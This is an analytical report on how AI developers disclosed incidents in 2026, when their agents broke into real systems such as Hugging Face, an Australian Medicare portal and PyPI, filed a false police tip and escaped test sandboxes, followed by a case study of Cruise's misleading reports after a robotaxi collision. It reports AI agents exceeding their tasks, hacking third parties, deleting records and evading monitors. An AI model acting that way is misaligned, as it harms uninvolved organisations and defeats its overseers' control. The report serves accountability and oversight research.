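The number of known victims grew too. OpenAI's first statement named only Hugging Face. On 28 July Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had hacked a Modal customer's assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It called these "a small number of cases". The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by 23 October OpenAI's wider review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These notices covered other incidents as well, so most of the organisations may be unconnected to the July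 attack.

OpenAI's explanation of the early July repair also changed. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Black Hat talk, wrote that the company had discovered the agents' messages, shut the operation down and removed the agents' ability to post. On 26 August OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders in charge had not known the message board existed. The first account suggests that the company recognised the danger and chose an inadequate remedy, whereas according to the later one it did not recognise the danger.

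Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report did not include the exact instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions could show whether anyone had told the agents to leave other systems alone. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on a separate episode that OpenAI had apparently not disclosed, involving its agents and a German wiki. Researchers saw signs that OpenAI's employees had probably learned of that activity and shut the agents down.

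Publishing an early account and revising it is better than waiting months for a perfect one, and OpenAI eventually published far more detail than most companies in this situation. Its early statements would have been more useful if they had separated confirmed facts from assumptions.

### Who has asked OpenAI to answer for it

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences against such attacks, and for the details of the hack so that others could study it. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive security work and contributed to Hugging Face's report on the attack.

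In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September and that the Federal Trade Commission is examining several AI companies, including OpenAI.

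Schneier, a security expert, asked why the US government was not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A prosecutor might struggle to show that OpenAI intended the break-in, because the agents acted without instructions. The warnings of May and June would matter more in a negligence case, where a court would decide whether the company took reasonable care.

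### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release in the summer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

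The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that, shortly before the pause, reports had emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

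OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause that began in September, and announced this on 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate across the barriers between them, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had fixed these weaknesses, blocked internet access and improved its ability to shut down runs.

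Before restarting, OpenAI tested the barriers with the same kind of agent that had broken through them, which was much better preparation than the repair in early July. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

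## Late notice to those affected: the Medicare portal and incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier tests and training runs for other break-ins. It found that on 18 June 2026 one of its agents had opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, during tests hosted by the same contractor. These were control incidents in internal testing, not failures of products on sale.

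### Two delays in the Medicare case

The agent had been assigned to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria, not to take a hacking test, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. There it made the server run its commands, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

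On 23 November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them in a timeline, which shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to detect the breach and then at least 29 days to notify the agency. These add up to 83 days instead of 84 because the breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* incorrectly reported that OpenAI had waited three months after detecting the breach; three months was the time since the breach itself.

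The two delays had different causes. OpenAI detected the breach late because it found it only through a search of old records, which the Hugging Face attack had prompted. The real-time monitoring it has since introduced could speed up detection, but it could not have shortened the 29 days, because OpenAI already knew about the breach by then.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI reported the breach at 2:42 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 10 September by emailing an address where Services Australia receives cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message about 35 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and after the weekend they began testing whether the weakness was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

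The portal had been open to the same attack for the 88 days since the agent got in. No evidence has emerged that anyone else used the weakness, but anyone who found it could have. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline four weeks earlier.

The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard of the breach late, on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia caused most of that delay because it wanted to verify and repair the fault first. But OpenAI could have shortened it by also calling a senior official, who would have known whom else to tell.

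### OpenAI's explanation and Australia's response

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said it had chosen the inbox because staff saw the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that OpenAI should have told the agency much sooner and should have contacted ministers directly.

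OpenAI could have sent a warning before it had all the facts. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline as a precaution knowing only that an agent had got in through the public reporting interface. The extra weeks also left at least one question unsettled. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo later reported that the agent had viewed some.

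Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting an embarrassing failure that it could probably have kept quiet. Kwon's admission also means that the victim's chance to respond depended entirely on when OpenAI chose to write.

Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. It had just told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The wider search went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). For that search, OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to go through 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Its agents had reached data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government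 websites.

By December the Australian government had set up a task force and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It had considered whether the breach broke existing law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting.

### A timetable that starts when the company is ready

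In September, OpenAI announced a system for disclosing incidents and published six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, The Indian Express reported. No US law required it to disclose them, as Fortune had noted earlier that month. According to news reports quoted by an Australian official, OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

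These deadlines would have done little to help Services Australia. They apply to publication, so OpenAI could meet them without telling the victim anything. The first also depends on OpenAI's own judgement that an incident is ready, and neither covers a case that needs a long investigation.

The Medicare breach was not among the six cases, although OpenAI had emailed the agency about a week earlier. An official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both sides agreed. The public learned of the breach in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it at the United Nations General Assembly. Around the same time, Transluce, an independent AI oversight group, reported that OpenAI agents had tried to extract data from the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American data sites.

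OpenAI cannot notify some of the people its agents have harmed. AI Central reported that agents had posted 53 user-uploaded images to public hosting sites. The company could not match the images to the accounts they came from, so it did not know whom to warn.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's check of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. Four of those six runs had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives the same count.

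In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

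Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified the three incidents by the second. Three days later, on 27 July, it sent notices to the affected organisations, and it published its account on 30 July. This was far quicker than OpenAI's notice to Services Australia. But Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It found them by reading transcripts of its own tests, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

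Anthropic's first search, in July, was also incomplete. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, one of the groups that had examined the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

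Anthropic also partly withdrew its explanation. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test setup and said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its targets were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

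The September report also shows that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which the July account did not mention. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an agreement that runs for at least eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### One contractor and four developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees. Anthropic said that neither company knew the machines were online until Anthropic's review, and that it told Irregular on 27 July. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular says it informed the affected developers in late July. Anthropic's review therefore seems to have exposed the fault at the other companies too, within a few days.

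Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems, but did not name the company (TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*). OpenAI acknowledged that, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack, one of its models had also reached the internet during an Irregular test and compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target.

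Google was the last to confirm its incident. Bloomberg reported on 18 September that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model broke into systems at three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one system and used credentials from a public code repository to enter the other two. If Irregular told Google in late July, as Irregular's statement implies, Google took about seven weeks to confirm the breach publicly.

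Irregular could have shortened that wait. When a journalist asked on 7 August whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem, the company declined to go into details while its investigation continued (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already informed the developers concerned. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have said, without naming Google, that another client was affected.

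The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was more open about a separate incident. It reported in August that during one of its tests, Mythos 5 had created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

The companies explained who was responsible in slightly different ways. OpenAI blamed a mistake in Irregular's test environment. Irregular called the first three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and stressed that no model had used a sophisticated attack to escape. Anthropic called the cause a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and said both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the logs. It also acknowledged that its instructions to Claude had set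 no limits on where to look for the hidden text, and it decided to approach repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Anthropic's approach is the most useful for preventing another incident. Irregular controlled the network, but each developer chose to supply a model without its usual safeguards and could have asked for proof that the machines were offline. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers to meet before they run such models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It is less clear who should pay for the damage. Martin asked Irregular and the three developers whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch, but none answered.

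### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

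Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Most of the delay therefore came before detection, whereas a large part of the delay in the Medicare case came after it. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator, and the police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*).

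Anthropic stopped the process and added a check for future tests. It had no obvious reason to take nine days to give notice, because it had the text of the single message involved and knew who had received it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The day before, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had assured the Australian inquiry that the company would report any misaligned activity to Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

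The table sets out how each incident came to light.

| Incident | Who discovered it or told the developer | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of old runs | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic's review of old tests | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic, January incident | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | Anthropic, September |
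| Meta, one company | Irregular | Meta's confirmation, 5 August |
| Google, three companies | Irregular, by its own account | Google's confirmation through Bloomberg, 18 September |
| Anthropic, police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic and the police, October |

Hugging Face had detected its own intruders, but Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two companies Anthropic reached in July did not know what had happened until a developer told them.

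### A vendor's count of 59 incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases and the exact model and version in 12%.

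The median combines the time to detect an incident with the time to disclose it, so it can't show which of the two was slow, and each problem needs a different remedy. It also measures the time until the public heard, which may be long after the victim did. Anthropic warned the victims three days before it published, while Services Australia knew for about two weeks before the prime minister spoke.

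Manifold's sources could bias the median in either direction. The ledger omits incidents that companies have kept secret. It could include a September incident by 30 October only if someone had disclosed it within 60 days, so the slowest recent cases are missing and the true median may be longer. But several developers searched old records in the summer of 2026 and found incidents from months earlier, which would lengthen the median for that period. One fault can also produce several entries, as Irregular's did.

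The figures for root causes depend on what Manifold counts as full disclosure, which IT Brew does not explain. A company may also not know the cause. Anthropic, for example, searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single one. Manifold also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they know too little about agents.

Another vendor's total is much higher. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga wrote that four AI developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, but that his own tally was probably over 80. He counted from developers' reports and other documented cases. The difference shows how much these totals depend on what each author includes. Manifold's ledger is good evidence that long delays are common among incidents that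 become public, but it doesn't show how long a typical incident stays hidden.

### Whether to warn first or investigate first

The case for early notice is strongest when the victim does not know about the breach. A warning lets the victim close the weakness before someone else finds it, check for damage the developer cannot see, and save its records. The Mitiga executive pointed out that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Services Australia was still checking its logs on 18 September, 91 days after the breach. If it had kept them for only 90 days, it would already have deleted the record of the agent's visit.

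Investigating before giving notice can prevent false alarms and wrong explanations. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but that companies had to balance responsibility with having their "ducks in a row". Anthropic's July account supports part of his argument, since the company disclosed quickly and later had to correct its explanation and its count. Early warnings also take up recipients' time, and a developer that reports every suspicious visit to hundreds of organisations may fill inboxes like the one where OpenAI's email sat unread.

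Anthropic's errors were mostly about why Claude had acted as it did, and the victims did not need to know that before changing their passwords. A perfect explanation in September would have helped them less than an earlier notice with those errors. A developer can tell the affected organisation when the intrusion happened and which route and addresses the agent used, say what is still uncertain, and correct the notice later. This is close to the policy Kwon described in October.

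Delay is easier to justify in telling the public. A detailed announcement can lead attackers to a weakness that is still open, and Lonas thought the date should depend partly on how long the company needs to close it. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, said it may be right to contact the people using the software before publishing. Once the weakness is closed, there is much less reason to wait. A victim may also want silence to avoid embarrassment, so its consent alone should not decide the date. Other organisations may have the same weakness, and taxpayers and patients have an interest in what happened to a public system.

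### The objection to "rogue"

Many news reports called the agents "rogue", and critics argue that the word moves blame from the company to its software. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of Tenable says that these models have no free will and pursue the goals their developers set, sometimes by a route the developers failed to anticipate. He thinks the word distracts companies from building firm technical limits, and regulators from enforcing liability. Tenable sells security products, so it would benefit if companies bought more such controls.

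Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University's Refugee Law Lab, made a broader complaint to The Indian Express. She said companies describe their systems as autonomous and hard to control when harm is spectacular, but as tools that someone misused when it is mundane. Either way the company avoids blame, which she calls "responsibility laundering".

The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want companies to be held responsible for unintended harm their agents cause, in internal tests as well as in products. They also acknowledge that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments than they had expected. The internet connection let Mythos 5 publish malware, but Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the model's reckless behaviour was also a cause. Anthropic would be responsible on either explanation, because it trained the model, removed its usual safeguards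 for the test and chose the contractor.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that local organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, partly because criminals could deliberately use agents to attack them. The advice is sensible, since he described the break-in at the Medicare portal as "not super-sophisticated". But Services Australia had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's testing, and it could not have prepared for an agent it did not know about.

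## Robotaxis: Cruise's collision and fleets that stopped in the road

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had the worst collision in its history on 2 October 2023, when one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. This was a malfunction, because the car's own software caused the second movement. Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the collision, whereas OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. But Cruise's staff left out the dragging, which was the most serious part.

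Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with confidential passages removed from Exponent's. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The law firm's timeline is strong evidence because it relies heavily on messages that staff sent at the time, but its judgements about their motives need more caution.

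### Why the car moved again

The pedestrian was crossing against a red light at about 9:29 p.m. and had paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, and its driver later fled. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at about 19 miles per hour.

Exponent concluded that this second impact "may not have been avoidable", and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In its statement on the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is more definite than Exponent's conclusion. Exponent also listed as a contributing factor the car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane.

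After the impact, the software used the last known positions of nearby objects to work out which part of the car had hit something. Those positions came largely from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The pedestrian was low on the ground, and the lidar detected only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision.

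That mistake determined the car's response. After a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side collision, the software used a milder response, driving to the outermost lane and stopping there. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better place to stop.

The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again and reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. Its sensors briefly detected her legs, but the software did not identify or track them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Cruise programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over, so the car might have dragged her much further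 if the software had not registered a fault.

Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The comparison with human drivers therefore favours Cruise only until the impact.

### What Cruise knew by morning

| Time, 2 and 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The collision |
| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives an alert |
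| 2:23 a.m. | A contractor's photographs of the scene are in Cruise's database |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers show senior leaders a chart of the car's movements |

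Cruise detected the second movement about six and a quarter hours after the collision, going by the time of the engineer's message. It could have known sooner, because the contractor had seen blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the stopped car. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting his pictures in the usual channel. He believed this was meant to protect the woman's privacy.

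Cruise also had remote operators in Arizona who monitored its cars and spoke to people at the scene. According to notes from an internal review, one of them had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the car and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Cruise did not interview the operators until 10 October, more than a week after the collision. Quinn Emanuel could not check the account because one operator declined an interview and another did not reply.

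Cruise had a written plan for its most serious incidents. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned the plan that night because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined an online "war room" instead, and nobody took charge of collecting the facts and passing them on. The leaders disbanded the group less than 24 hours after the collision. Some employees proposed a smaller team to follow the case, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set up the team.

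### The version that reporters got

Staff in the war room concentrated on the press. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole collision, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a short video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, so it had good reason to correct the story. Over a shared screen, its staff showed reporters a slowed-down version that ended before the Cruise car dragged her.

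Just after midnight, the communications team also drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Its writers did not know this was false. By the end of the 6:45 meeting the company's leaders knew, but decided not to change their public statement. One participant recalled the argument that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited the statement. Staff kept giving the false line to news organisations well into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it.

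A local politician told a Forbes reporter that Cruise's car had dragged the woman. The reporter asked Cruise on 5 October whether this was true, and Cruise did not reply. Forbes published the claim the next day, apparently the first public report of the dragging. Cruise removed the false line from its notes for reporters on 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected, and described the dragging publicly on 24 October.

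Cruise was still giving reporters a statement that its leaders knew was wrong when its head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". A company can decline to release a video, particularly one that shows a badly injured person, but that does not justify giving reporters false information.

### What each authority saw

Cruise planned to show officials the full video and wait for their questions, which its staff called letting the video speak for itself. The first important test of this plan was a video call with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Notes from the preparatory meeting record a senior Cruise lawyer's view that the dragging was the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer about the dragging to use if NHTSA asked.

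The engineer who played the video had a poor internet connection at home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. He paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it, so NHTSA's officials did not see what followed and could not ask about it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it | 3 October, by upload |
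| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The two sides disagree about which video Cruise played; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October, by upload |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and Cruise answered questions about the dragging | 3 October, on screen |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Cruise telephoned and did not mention the dragging | 19 October, with written answers |

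The meeting with San Francisco's departments shows that officials could easily have understood what had happened, but whether an authority learned of the dragging that day depended on an engineer's internet connection. The city officials replayed the video as many as half a dozen times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four employees there had never seen the full video, and one described the moment the car started again as a "jolt of lightning".

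The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees at that meeting said they had played the full version, and an examination of the engineer's computer could not determine which version was shown. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video but considered the dispute unimportant, because Cruise should have described the dragging in words either way. The DMV first learned of the dragging from another government agency. The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video during their telephone call.

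Some employees noticed the omission and did not correct it. One told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting said afterwards that they had "dodged a bullet". Staff also knew that the video had failed in front of two regulators, and they could have corrected the omission with a short email that afternoon.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which a bad connection cannot explain. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise assigned the writing to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to two lawyers who had attended the NHTSA meeting that morning. They and the communications staff made small wording changes, but nobody raised the dragging.

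Before filing the second report, which was due ten days after the crash, the paralegal asked colleagues for news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that nothing had changed and filed the same description again without a lawyer reviewing it. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

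### Three weeks before the fleet stopped

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked senior leaders whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no. They thought the evidence was too weak to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

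By Cruise's count, the collision was the first in more than five million miles of driving to injure a pedestrian, so those miles provided almost no evidence of what the cars would do after hitting one. The cars shared the faulty software, and any of them might have moved off in the same way after hitting someone else low on the ground. Cruise could have considered a smaller step than a shutdown, such as requiring a remote operator's permission before a car moved after any collision.

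The authorities acted before Cruise did. On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, covering this collision and three other incidents. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet might also respond unsafely after a collision with a pedestrian, and that Cruise had hindered the department's assessment of the risk by not disclosing the second movement.

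On 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets. Its cars could still run with a human safety driver. Cruise had detected the dragging within hours, but it took 21 days to contain the fault in California, where it acted under a government order, and 24 days elsewhere.

Cruise filed a recall for 950 vehicles on 2 November. A recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration that its vehicles have a safety defect and that it will provide a remedy. The remedy can be a software update, as it was here. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October, and promised to install it in every driverless car before putting the fleet back into service.

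Cruise ran these cars itself, so it did not have to find hundreds of owners and persuade them to accept the update. That makes a software recall much easier for a robotaxi company than for an ordinary carmaker. But the recall did not stop any cars, because the fleet had already been off the road for almost a week. Even a company that can update its whole fleet has to decide what the cars should do while its engineers write the fix.

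Vogt resigned in November. In December Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and by the time Quinn Emanuel reported in January, 11 people involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left. The law firm recommended a small crisis team under one leader, to stay in place until the crisis ended. It also recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior safety officer or engineer approve every crash report.

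### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that Cruise uploaded the full video for NHTSA and showed it to the city's departments the day after the collision. Cruise would have had little reason to give other authorities proof of the dragging if it had been trying to hide it from the DMV.

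Ten months later, Cruise admitted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). The false record was the report Cruise filed on 3 October. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the government will not pursue the charge if Cruise meets its obligations for three years. Those obligations include a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

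The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. NHTSA already had the video when the written report arrived about an hour later, so the omission could not have hidden the dragging from anyone there who watched to the end. But a company's admission of a crime is stronger evidence than a favourable finding by a law firm it hired. No court has tested the admission, since companies sign such agreements to avoid a trial, and prosecutors did not say in their announcement which employee had the intent.

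Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the results, and providing witnesses and confidential documents. They also took into account that the employees responsible had left. The published report made Cruise look careless and badly led, but it helped the company avoid a trial.

### What the collision and the concealment cost

| Payment | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
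| Reported settlement with the pedestrian | $8,000,000 | Her injuries |
| Penalty to NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | The false report |
| Penalty to the CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information |

The three penalties for the concealment total $2,112,500, and the reported settlement for the collision was nearly four times that. This comparison leaves out money that can't be assigned to one cause or the other. It is also rough, because the settlement figure comes from SFist (2024), a local news site, and Cruise's conduct after the collision may have increased the settlement.

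The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain itself and accused the company of making misleading public comments. The CPUC later fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the final sum was the most that state law allowed, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024). A fine of that size could hardly deter a company backed by GM. SFist noted that the state had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

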